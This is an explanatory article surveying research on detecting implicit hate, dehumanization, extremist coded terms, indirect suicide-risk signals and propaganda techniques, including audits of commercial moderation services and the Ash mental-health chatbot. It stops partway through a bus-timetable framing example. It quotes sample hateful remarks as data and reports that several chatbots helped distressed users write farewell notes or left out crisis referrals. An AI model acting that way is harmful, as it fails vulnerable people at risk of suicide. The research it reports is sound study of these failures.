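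The researchers then built a system that sorts each comment and treats the categories differently. An encoder classifier based on BERT judges the shallow comments alone. For targeted comments, a language model writes an explanation, which a classifier reads together with the comment. For context-dependent ones, a language model guesses the missing situation with the help of written rules that it revised during training. The language model for English was GPT-4, from 2023. The table gives accuracy on the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of English social media posts:

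| Category | Encoder classifier alone | Method chosen for the category |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 82% | 82% (the same method) |
| Targeted | 67% | 84% |
| Context-dependent | 66% | 81% |

The encoder classifier was about 15 percentage points less accurate on comments that require the reader to fill in something unstated, and most of that gap closed when a language model supplied the missing information. Accuracy does not separate misses from false alarms, so the gap may include both.

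The results support the sorting itself less strongly. The language model with its written rules also outperformed the encoder classifier on shallow comments, 89% to 82%, so the main reason to use the encoder classifier for those comments is speed. It takes about 0.03 seconds per comment, while the language model takes seconds or even tens of seconds. When the researchers replaced the automatic sorting with the moderators' own categories, overall accuracy rose only from 82.3% to 82.9%.

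Two of the system's misses show the difference between failing to draw an inference and lacking information. One comment said that a woman who had won promotion so fast must really know how to communicate with male bosses. Most adults understand the sexual insinuation in "communicate", but the system classified the remark as harmless. The other was "I'm sure you'll enjoy the new camp facilities", which the gold label marks as an allusion to the persecution of a minority. A person who saw only that sentence would probably judge it harmless too. A model can generate both a sinister setting and a holiday camp as possible contexts, but that does not establish which is real.

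### How Latent Hatred and ToxiGen came about

To avoid the bias of keyword searches, ElSherief and colleagues chose the three most-followed Twitter accounts in each of eight ideological clusters of American hate groups and collected about 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then removed those that an existing classifier labelled offensive and those that contained a listed slur or swear word. The corpus therefore consists largely of text that older tools do not flag, so a word list's high miss rate on it is partly a result of how the researchers chose the texts.

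Three crowd workers labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or neither. All three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, though at least two agreed on 95.3%. The majority labelled 4,909 of roughly 19,100 tweets as implicit hate and 933 as explicit hate. When crowd workers applied the six finer categories, they agreed less than 30% of the time, so the researchers trained three assistants for that task. The assistants reached kappas of 0.55 to 0.61. They also rejected 756 of the 4,909 implicit-hate tweets, about 15%, as not hateful.

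Inferiority, irony and threats were rare in what remained, with only 57 threats, for example. The researchers enlarged these three categories with tweets that a classifier had picked out and with posts from other datasets. Their best classifier, an augmented version of BERT, then missed these shares of each category:

| Category | Missed |
|---|---|
| Incitement | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 29.6% |
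| Stereotypes and misinformation | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | 12.3% |
| Irony | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | 5.5% |

The three categories with the lowest miss rates are the three that the researchers enlarged. They had warned that examples found by a classifier may be easier than others, and that posts from other datasets have features that reveal their source. The 9.3% miss rate for irony is therefore poor evidence that classifiers handle irony well. Before 2021, most of the examples needed for a fair test did not exist in labelled form.

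Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to generate *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 groups. They did this partly because they were concerned that most mentions of minorities in collected data are hostile, so classifiers learn to treat a group's name as a sign of hate. They gave GPT-3 lists of harmless or hostile sentences about a group and had it continue in the same manner. The harmless sentences came from blogs and news articles, the hostile ones from hate forums and Reddit, and people gradually added the best of the model's own sentences to the lists. Half of the generated statements were meant to be toxic, and 98.2% of the dataset contains no profanity or slurs. For about 14,000 statements, the researchers used a classifier's scores to steer the model toward difficult cases.

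Most of the labels in ToxiGen record what the prompt asked for, which is not always what the model wrote. Annotators checked statements generated from 62 hostile prompts and judged 42 of the 62 ordinary outputs to be toxic (67.7%), but only 25 of the 62 steered ones (40.3%). Labels from harmless prompts were much more reliable, at 95.2% and 92.1%. If a test takes its labels from the prompts, a classifier that correctly passes a harmless statement can be counted as missing a toxic one. The smaller, human-labelled part of ToxiGen is therefore a better test.

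Training on ToxiGen improved classifiers much more on ToxiGen itself than on other data. The AUC of HateBERT, an encoder classifier, rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's human-checked statements, but only from 0.60 to 0.67 on the *Latent Hatred* corpus. People took 90.5% of the machine-written statements for human writing. The classifier probably learned patterns in GPT-3's style that human readers do not notice and that real posts lack.

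### What deployed systems let through

Both datasets have since become tests for systems in commercial use. The auditors in *Lost in Moderation* sent about five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective between March and August 2024. They drew on four datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments has long comments with explicit hate, HateXplain has short posts with explicit hate, and SBIC and ToxiGen represent implicit hate. For ToxiGen, they used only statements on which all the human annotators agreed. Each cell gives the miss rate and then the false positive rate, in per cent:

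| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 | 25 / 13 | 52 / 7 |
| Google | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 | 22 / 50 | 36 / 39 |
| Microsoft | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 | 42 / 32 | 64 / 16 |
| OpenAI | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 | 53 / 9 | about 54 / 6 |
| Perspective | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 | 55 / 22 | 75 / 1 |

The 54% figure for OpenAI corrects the 33.2% printed in the paper. On a balanced set, 33.2% would give an accuracy of about 81%, but the paper reports 70.3%. The same calculation reproduces the reported accuracy of the other four services on ToxiGen.

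Every service missed a larger share of ToxiGen than of either explicit dataset. Brevity alone cannot explain this, since HateXplain posts are also short. The low miss rates on HateXplain are less impressive than they look, because the services also flagged 41% to 77% of its harmless posts. Google's service had few misses for a similar reason. It classed 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people as toxic, although half of the 400 were harmless.

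Some of the misses come from where the threshold is set. Perspective missed 75% of the hateful ToxiGen statements, yet its AUC was 0.83, so a hateful statement usually scored higher than a harmless one. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them, but it would also have raised the false alarm rate above 1%. OpenAI's AUC was 0.87. Microsoft's was only 0.67, so moving its threshold would help much less. On texts about LGBTQIA+ people, Microsoft's scores were no better than chance, with a group-level AUC of 0.49, compared with 0.71 for texts about women. Most of the services also missed a lot of hate against disabled people.

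Shukla and colleagues audited Twitch's AutoMod in December 2024 and January 2025. They used programs to post about 300,000 messages and record what a viewer would see, what AutoMod blocked and why. All the filters for discrimination were normally at their strictest. AutoMod caught 41% of the hateful messages from DynaHate, a dataset that people wrote to be hard for classifiers, and 19% of those from SBIC. It caught only 6 to 7% of those from ToxiGen and the *Latent Hatred* corpus, the two implicit-hate datasets mentioned earlier. The auditors counted an SBIC post as hateful only if all its annotators had found it offensive, so the SBIC messages were not borderline cases.

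The results for hate against disabled people suggest that wording matters more than the target. The filter for that subject caught 44% of such messages in DynaHate, 22% in SBIC and 3% in ToxiGen. The slur test described earlier varied the wording directly. AutoMod let through all 110 original messages, then blocked all of them once they contained slurs. A slur makes a message more offensive, so some change in the results was reasonable, but the original messages were already offensive.

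Once an AutoMod filter was on, raising its level improved performance by only about 1%. The auditors also gave Twitch's written guidelines to general language models, which did better than AutoMod on the same kind of material without any training for the task. Technology available in early 2025 could therefore catch some of the text that AutoMod missed. The audits do not show how the current versions of these services perform.

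### Metaphor and the denial of humanity

Dehumanizing language describes people as less than fully human. The obvious form compares them to vermin, and a classifier can learn the usual animal names. Assenmacher, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Explicit*, divide the subject more finely, using a psychological theory by Nick Haslam. People can be likened to animals or to machines, and either comparison can be explicit or implicit:

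| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | Group X are cockroaches | Group X are childlike, coarse or without morals |
| Machine | Group X are robots | Group X are cold, rigid or without a will of their own |

Earlier datasets mostly cover explicit comparisons of people to animals. Words for animals and machines are also unreliable signs of hostility, since calling an athlete a machine is praise. Assenmacher and colleagues therefore searched Twitter and Reddit for posts that resembled statements from psychological questionnaires, such as the claim that a group makes childish decisions. They had people annotate 16,000 posts in English and German. Models trained on these posts did better than general models given only a prompt, even when the prompt included a few examples.

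*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024, revised July 2025) tested four general models on 906 dehumanizing entries from DynaHate and 906 others, some hateful and some harmless. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well, with an accuracy of 84.6%. In their best configurations, Qwen2.5-7B reached 73%, Mistral-7B 67% and GPT-4.1 mini 50%, no better than guessing. Claude's F1 and accuracy together imply that it missed about 7% of the dehumanizing entries and wrongly flagged about 24% of the others.

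When all the other entries were hateful too, Claude's accuracy fell to 78.4% with five examples in the prompt; without them it was 54.2%. The improvement came from a stricter standard for a positive answer, much as if the researchers had raised a threshold, although Saffari and colleagues credit the examples. Their figures indicate this because the prompt with examples asked whether dehumanization was blatant, subtle or absent, and the 78.4% counts only "blatant" as a positive answer. If "subtle" also counts, accuracy with the same examples is 53.9%, because Claude then finds 98% of the dehumanizing entries but also puts about 90% of the other hate in the same category.

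Mistral missed dehumanization most often when it targeted groups such as refugees and South Asians, and Claude when it targeted groups such as immigrants and lesbians. Both models also mislabeled other hate against gay men, Chinese people and trans people as dehumanization, Mistral more often than Claude. False alarms outnumbered misses for most groups. Many of these errors would not matter to a platform that forbids all hate, since an insult mistaken for dehumanization breaks the rules either way.

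Most of the misses the researchers describe are implied comparisons. In one, the writer asks whether a dog or a member of a certain group is smarter, then answers that this is an easy question to start with. The test contains few such cases because the definition behind its labels centres on terms like "rats" and "insects". Claude's low miss rate is therefore much weaker evidence about the two implicit forms in the table than about explicit comparisons.

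### Why insider terms go out of date

Extremist groups develop vocabularies that outsiders cannot follow. De Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) studied two of these vocabularies in *IYKYK*, using 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. Some terms are new words, while others are dog whistles, ordinary words that the group has given a second meaning. They quote a linguist who wrote that the Incels vocabulary was developing "at a rate that almost escapes linguistic description".

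Word lists become outdated as coded language changes, and so do trained classifiers, because their weights reflect the language of their training data. A classifier trained on *Latent Hatred* has learned the coded terms of 2015 to 2017. A careful system might detect a new word because it is unfamiliar, but a dog whistle is more likely to pass because the classifier has seen the word thousands of times in harmless sentences. Test sets also become outdated, so a classifier can keep its high score on an old test while it misses more and more of the current terms. Many language models have a further disadvantage because developers often remove toxic text from the training data, and the forums where insiders use these terms contain a lot of it.

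De Kock and colleagues tested how well models know such terms. They used a statistical method to pick 3,050 candidate words from each forum, and sociologists who specialise in these groups confirmed 1,401 insider terms for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024, was the best of seven open models at identifying the insider terms, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Part of the difference comes from how the words are formed. Of the Incels terms, 570 contain one of seven recurring word parts, so a model that knows the parts can often recognise a new compound, but this doesn't help it with familiar words that have a second meaning.

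Recognising a term is also easier than understanding it. In one post, Llama 3.3 took a slang word for suicide to mean forming romantic relationships, and a reference to mass murder to mean extreme distress. The model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly without any context, and 90.3% when the prompt included ten recent posts that used the term. It could evidently work out a term's meaning once it had examples of its use. A monitoring system could supply such examples by retrieving recent posts from the relevant community, if someone collects them and knows which community to look at.

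When the prompt included example posts, most models recognised more of the insider terms but also mistook more ordinary words for insider terms. A post that contains an insider term is not necessarily hateful, since members also use these terms to discuss harmless subjects and to show that they belong. A system that flags every post with a known term will therefore flag much ordinary conversation.

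Another remedy is to train an encoder classifier further on forum posts before teaching it the task. This raised macro-F1 on two tasks concerning radical content by 3.6% and 5.2%. It helped even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology, so the classifier must have learned something more general than one group's vocabulary. There is little evidence on dog whistles in particular. De Kock and colleagues note that an earlier study with a glossary of 300 dog whistles used only five examples to test whether a model could recognise them in real posts.

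### Consulting simulated members of a group

Members of a group can point out hostility that outsiders overlook, but no platform can keep members of every group on call. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework*, simulate them instead. Their system runs on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. One copy of the model acts as moderator. It receives a text and the name of the group concerned, labels the text hateful, not hateful or unsure, and decides whether to consult a second copy. If it does, the program retrieves Wikipedia pages about the group and uses them to set up the second copy as a member of that group. The moderator then reconsiders its label using the second copy's response.

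The researchers tested the system on 100 human-labelled ToxiGen texts for each of six groups and compared it with three ways of prompting the same model:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 42% | 2.3% |
| Prompt with examples | 51% | 3.5% |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 59% | 4.5% |
| Consultation | 75% | 3.1% |

Compared with step-by-step reasoning, consultation reduced the misses from 41 to 25 in every 100 hateful texts without adding false alarms. A stricter threshold cannot do both, so the system became better at distinguishing hateful texts from others. The paper reports that consultation had the highest recall for every group, but its results for texts about Black people show recall of 80% with consultation and 82% with either examples or step-by-step reasoning. The largest gains over step-by-step reasoning were for texts about Jewish people,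 from 46% to 75%, and Muslims, from 56% to 79%.

Gajewska and colleagues also ran the moderator without advice, and its average recall dropped to 35%. For texts about LGBTQ people, its recall was 0%, compared with 43% for the same model with a plain prompt. The option of answering "unsure" may have made the moderator less likely to choose a label without advice. That makes the unaided moderator a poor baseline, and the comparison with step-by-step reasoning gives a fairer measure of what consultation adds.

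The design suits some forms of implicit hate better than others. Wikipedia documents well-known stereotypes and historical events, so a simulated member can explain why a wish to return to an earlier era is hostile to a group that the law oppressed at the time. Wikipedia is much less likely to cover a dog whistle that appeared last month. The system also relies on metadata or another classifier to identify the target group before it can consult a simulated member, but euphemisms and dog whistles conceal which group that is.

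One of the remaining errors was a remark that most of the people who sell snacks and clean up at the cinema belong to a certain ethnic group. The remark repeats a stereotype about which jobs suit that group, but it is worded as an observation. In another, the writer asked why women were still fighting for the vote when they already had it. The premise is true in most countries, and the system treated the whole sentence as a statement of fact. A reader can see the hostility only by noticing that the question reduces every demand for equality to one that women have already won.

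## Indirect signs of suicide and self-harm risk

Like hostile writers, people in distress leave things unsaid, but for different reasons. They may feel ashamed, or want to see how a listener reacts before they say more. Platforms and chatbot companies look for signs of suicide and self-harm risk mainly so they can offer help, such as a crisis line number. When a classifier misses these signs, someone who may need help isn't offered it.

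Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's own life. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit ideation, which the writer states, from implicit ideation, which the writer conveys through metaphor, sarcasm or subtle cues. A typical hint is a remark that other people would be better off without the writer. Many hints are ambiguous. "I can't do this anymore" may refer to a job or to life, and a student who writes that an exam is killing them is almost certainly not expressing suicidal thoughts.

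A direct denial of suicidal thoughts does not rule out risk either. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 clinical study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their final conversations. A denial still has some value as evidence, since people who are not at risk also deny suicidal thoughts, but a classifier that always accepts one will miss some of the most serious cases.

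### Why one message may not be enough

Some people develop a private shorthand. One user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, explained a system of shapes and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, with colours for how strong the urge was. Later the user typed only the codes, and Ash's safety classifier did not flag them because nothing in those messages mentioned self-harm. The chatbot, which had the earlier explanation, recognised the codes and offered crisis resources. A system can collect posts from a community that uses a dog whistle, but a code with one user can be understood only from that user's own conversations.

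Risk can also emerge from a series of messages that are each unremarkable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can take on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress, even if those signs came in a separate conversation. OpenAI therefore has a model write "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of difficult suicide and self-harm cases, its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations and, with GPT-5.5 Instant, by 39% across separate conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so these gains do not show how many replies still fail.

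### The Ash audit

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot itself is supposed to detect risk and mention crisis resources such as 988, the US crisis line. A separate classifier independently monitors what the user types. A fast model tuned for high recall flags messages that may indicate risk, and a slower language model checks them to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

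The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language-model judge assessed each conversation four times for suicide or self-harm risk, using the whole conversation and background from the user's earlier ones. For the September sample, they counted a conversation as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least one of the four runs. That gave the clinicians more work than they could sustain, so the researchers required three for the December sample.

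They then set aside the conversations that the classifier had also flagged. Two psychologists reviewed each remaining conversation to decide whether it really contained risk and, if so, whether the chatbot had offered crisis resources. A third resolved disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier also flagged | 300 | 156 | 456 |
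| Clinicians reviewed | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot offered crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |

The clinicians confirmed 80 risk conversations that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three concerned self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation near the end. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no hotline. In the last, it helped the user through an urge without mentioning resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. In at least two of these cases, the chatbot seems to have recognised the risk but left out the referral.

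### What the headline rate conceals

Stamatis and colleagues report an end-to-end failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. This understates how often people at risk got no help, because the clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800. The paper's methods section defines the rate as a share of clinician-confirmed risk conversations, which would make it 3 out of 80, or 3.75%. That is probably too high, because the classifier had missed all 80. If the 456 conversations flagged by both the judge and the classifier were all true cases, adding them to the 80 would make the rate 3 out of 536, or 0.56%.

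The headline also combines the two safeguards, which hides how the classifier did by itself. No clinician reviewed the 456, so nobody knows how many of them were true cases. The assumption kindest to the classifier is that all of them were. Even then, it missed 80 of the 536 true cases:

80 / (80 + 456) = 80 / 536 ≈ 15%

This figure would be higher if any of the 456 were false alarms. If only half were true cases, the classifier would have missed 80 of 308, or 26%. A company running the same classifier with a less attentive chatbot could therefore have a much higher failure rate than Ash's.

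The 15% is a minimum only for the conversations that the judge flagged. As a check independent of the judge, clinicians reviewed a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations without seeing the judge's or classifier's output. They found risk in six, or 1%, which suggests about 200 risk conversations in the whole set. The 80 confirmed misses would be 40% of those. But six cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the true total could plausibly be as high as about 430, which would make the 80 misses 19%. The published results for these six conversations cover the judge and the chatbot but not the classifier, whose score would have been the most direct evidence.

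The judge flagged all six, so its measured recall is 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 100%. The interval is wide because six cases is a small sample. A judge with a true recall of 70% would catch all six about 12% of the time, and one with a true recall of 54% would do so about 2.5% of the time, which is the conventional cut-off for the interval's lower end. The judge could therefore be missing almost half of all risk conversations. If both it and the classifier missed some, those conversations never reached the clinicians, and the count of 80 is too low.

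The chatbot also offered crisis resources in all six cases. Using a shortcut called the rule of three, the researchers conclude from this that failures make up at most about 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of conversations contained risk, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean that half of the people at risk got no crisis resources.

The judge's instructions also limit what the audit could find. They warn that false alarms damage a user's trust, and in most cases they rule out flagging a user who denies any intention to act, engages with therapy and seeks help, even if the user also expresses a passive wish to be dead. This rule is clinically defensible, but it excludes some indirect cases in which a denial is misleading.

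Four of the six researchers, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which has an obvious interest in a low failure rate. The transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Still, the paper reports the counts at every step, including those needed to calculate how much the classifier missed.

### Noticing risk and responding to it

Researchers without access to private conversations have to write or generate their test cases. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, built DeepSuiMind, a benchmark of 1,308 texts. They combined patterns that psychologists associate with suicidal thinking, such as feeling detached from life or treating one setback as total failure, with situations such as unemployment or bereavement. They then had a language model write texts that conveyed the thoughts without stating them.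 They kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

Eight models then replied to the texts, and GPT-4 graded the replies. A suitable reply had to encourage the person to seek professional or social support. It could not intensify the distress, offer only general reassurance or encourage dependence on AI. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, gave suitable replies to 86% of the texts. The other seven models ranged from 36% to 64%, with GPT-4o mini at 59%.

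The paper concludes that most of the models are poor at detecting implicit ideation, but Li and colleagues didn't ask the models whether the texts contained any. A model can detect the risk and still fail by leaving out a referral. The researchers also gave the models a hint that the person had been expressing "existential concerns about purpose, belonging, and meaning". If failure to detect the risk were the main problem, the hint should have helped. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but the share of suitable replies fell for six, including DeepSeek-R1, where it dropped from 61% to 34%. The hint didn't mention suicide, so this is only weak evidence about what the models had detected.

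*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, replied to real posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with and without more explicit information. Without it, the models' replies to between 18% and 64% of posts from a Reddit support forum had at least one fault on a 29-item checklist. Labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content made the models engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, whereas clinicians' written instructions on how to respond did. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that other new research found a similar split, with chatbots good at spotting distress but often poor at referring people to help. A low score for replies therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has low recall in detecting risk.

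The same caution applies to companies' own tests. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, but in only 86% of multi-message scenarios. The longer scenarios also tested more kinds of behaviour, such as whether Claude asked clarifying questions, so differences in detection may explain little of the gap. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to trigger a crisis banner, but did not publish that classifier's recall.

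Simulated conversations can test longer exchanges on a large scale. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes more than 50,000 simulated conversations that the nonprofit Transluce ran with dozens of models. The leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. Axios' *Study* (2026), on the same evaluation, adds that other research found that leading chatbots are getting better at detecting overt signs but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods.

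How well such tests represent indirect language depends on the simulated users. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations in which language models played people who varied in how openly they disclosed their thoughts. Clinicians who rated the chatbots' safety agreed with one another at 0.77 on a scale that, like kappa, corrects for chance. A language-model judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81, so a judge can apply a detailed rubric about as consistently as clinicians do. But the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism and for how well they showed the intended level of disclosure. A model instructed to be guarded may reveal more than a guarded person would, which would make the test too easy.

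### Sending unclear posts to larger models

Song and colleagues measured detection directly. They combined a small encoder classifier, for its speed, with a large language model, for its better inference. BERT first scores each post. The system accepts BERT's answer if the post is short and the score is clearly high or low, and sends all other posts to a second stage.

The second stage has two versions. In one, three copies of a language model vote, one prompted to be extremely sensitive, one to be sceptical and one to use balanced professional judgement, and BERT breaks ties. In the other, a language model extracts features such as the level of distress, any hint of farewell and whether the wording is metaphorical. Older statistical classifiers then combine these with BERT's score.

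The researchers trained BERT on Reddit posts, half from a suicide support forum and half from a forum for teenagers. They tested the systems on other posts from those forums and on a 1,605-post version of DeepSuiMind. The false positive rates below follow from the recall and F1 scores that they report for the Reddit posts:

| System | Recall, implicit posts | Recall, Reddit | False positive rate, Reddit |
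|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 88% | 97% | 2% |
| GPT-5, balanced prompt | 52% | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-5, sceptical prompt | 56% | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-5, highly sensitive prompt | 99% | 100% | 82% |
| Two stages, statistical classifiers | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| Two stages, language-model vote | 99.9% | 99% | 4% |

GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 52% or 99% of the implicit posts, depending on its prompt. Under the highly sensitive prompt, it had to answer "suicide" whenever it was in doubt, and it flagged about 82% of the posts from the teenagers' forum. Its high recall therefore came largely from flagging most posts. The two-stage systems did much better on Reddit, with high recall and few false alarms. However, each Reddit post is labeled only by the forum it came from, so a classifier can score well by learning how the two forums differ in subject and style. A post by someone worried about a friend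 would also be labeled suicidal if it appeared outside the teenagers' forum.

The 99.9% score for implicit posts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the implicit set contains no harmless posts and a program that flagged everything would score 100%. The two-stage system has not been tested on telling veiled references to suicide from ordinary sadness.

The test also bypassed the riskiest part of the design, the first-stage filter, because every implicit post went to the second stage. Length may often have been the reason, since the posts averaged 420 tokens and BERT could process only 256. In use, a short hint that BERT scores as harmless with high confidence would never reach the larger models. About two thirds of the Reddit test posts stopped at the first stage. The design works for posts with uncertain scores, but posts that the small classifier systematically misses can get confidently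 low scores. OpenAI's practice of using small classifiers to select content for a reasoning model, described earlier, carries the same risk.

### How common such conversations are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put this at roughly 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The estimate for users leaves out anyone who showed only implicit signs.

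OpenAI describes these conversations as difficult to detect and measure, and warns that its estimates may change significantly. Because the conversations are so rare, small differences in method can greatly change the numbers. OpenAI accepts some false positives to miss fewer real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

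If 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts, a million messages contain 500 such messages. A hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would flag 450 of them, along with about 1,000 harmless messages. Counting all 1,450 flags as true cases would overestimate the true number almost threefold. A detector that seldom flagged harmless messages but missed most hints would underestimate it. OpenAI's post reports neither the precision nor the recall of its detector, so readers can't tell whether its estimates are likely to be too high or too low.

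## Propaganda and slanted framing

The indirect messages discussed so far usually contain some hint of what the writer means. A slanted news article may contain none, because a writer can mislead readers by leaving out a fact.

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) uses a standard definition of propaganda as a deliberate and systematic attempt to shape how people see things and what they do, to further the propagandist's aims. Propaganda in this sense need not be false. A classifier can't observe whether an attempt is deliberate, so researchers ask people to label something they can judge from the text. In technique detection, labellers mark particular devices in a passage, such as name-calling or appeals to fear. In article classification, they decide whether a whole article is propaganda, or which side it favours. In narrative support, they decide whether a document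 endorses one specified story, for example that sanctions against Russia mainly hurt Europe.

A system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. For example, a news report that quotes a politician's insult contains name-calling but may be fair, while a calm column may endorse a propaganda narrative throughout without using any listed technique.

### Detecting named techniques

Most work on propaganda techniques builds on a 2019 scheme that lists 18 of them. Some depend on wording, such as loaded language (strongly emotional words). Others are faults of argument. A straw man misstates an opponent's position, whataboutism answers a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy, and a red herring changes the subject.

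SemEval-2020 Task 11, a research competition, used a version of the scheme reduced to 14 techniques. According to Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, its data consisted of 536 news articles with 8,981 marked passages. In one part of the competition, systems had to find the passages. In the other, they received the passages and had to name the technique in each, and the best F1 was 0.62. That score measures how well the best system told techniques apart, not how many passages it would have missed.

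Creanga and colleagues tested newer models on the same articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, reached 0.64, which they present as a new record. But they had changed the task, giving the model a whole article and asking which techniques appeared anywhere in it. The articles contain about 17 marked passages each, and loaded language is the most common technique, so a program that reported loaded language every time would usually be right. Gemini's F1 varied greatly between techniques:

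| Technique | F1 |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.94 |
| Name-calling | 0.82 |
| Flag-waving (appeal to national or group feeling) | 0.69 |
| Whataboutism | 0.43 |
| Black-and-white fallacy (only two choices) | 0.29 |
| Bandwagon (everyone else agrees) | 0.18 |

The paper calls the 0.64 a macro-F1, but the unweighted average of its scores for the 14 techniques is 0.52. The higher figure pools all the decisions, which gives the common techniques more weight.

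Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *ProBel*, tested more recent models on single sentences, using a later scheme of 23 techniques. About 28% of their English sentences contain at least one technique. The table gives the better result of two prompts for each general model, and the best result from any model that the researchers trained for the task:

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best trained model |
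|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda or not (macro-F1) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Which techniques (pooled F1) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Which words, and which technique (pooled F1) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 0.42 on the first task, which is what a program that always answered "not propaganda" would score. They therefore detected some propaganda, but they were poor at identifying what kind it was. The comparison leaves out the stronger models released since.

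The average scores also hide techniques that a system misses completely. Kmainasi and colleagues trained one seven-billion-parameter model on all the tasks in English and Arabic. On English sentences, its F1 was 0.44 for loaded language and 0.05 for exaggeration. Its F1 for causal oversimplification (blaming a complicated problem on a single cause) was 0, so it identified none of the 40 test sentences that used that technique. It also scored 0 on ten of the eleven rarest techniques. These misses are systematic, though the model had few examples to learn from.

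People also find some of these techniques hard to recognise. In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026), native speakers annotated parliamentary debates and social media posts for 25 techniques. They had most trouble with the ones that resemble ordinary reasoning, such as the straw man and the red herring. A reader has to remember what the opponent said, perhaps several paragraphs earlier, to recognise the first, and notice that the subject has changed without good reason to recognise the second.

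Five general models from 2024 and 2025 showed a similar pattern on single sentences from that collection. Their F1 was between 0.26 and 0.56 for attacks on reputation, but between 0.08 and 0.28 for distraction, which includes straw men and red herrings. Part of this gap exists because distraction is rarer. False alarms can easily outnumber correct flags in a rare category, which lowers F1 even if the detector is equally good at recognising it. But a model given one sentence also cannot compare it with what an opponent said earlier.

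Fact-checking tools already include propaganda classifiers. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes one that highlights suspicious sentences and lets the user adjust the threshold. The classifier's average macro-F1 for 23 techniques in nine languages is 0.24.

### How true statements mislead

Framing means selecting and wording facts so that one interpretation seems natural. Suppose a town introduces a new bus timetable, with these results:

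| | Month before | Month after |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 20 | 30 |
| Passengers | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Buses on time | 80% | 90% |

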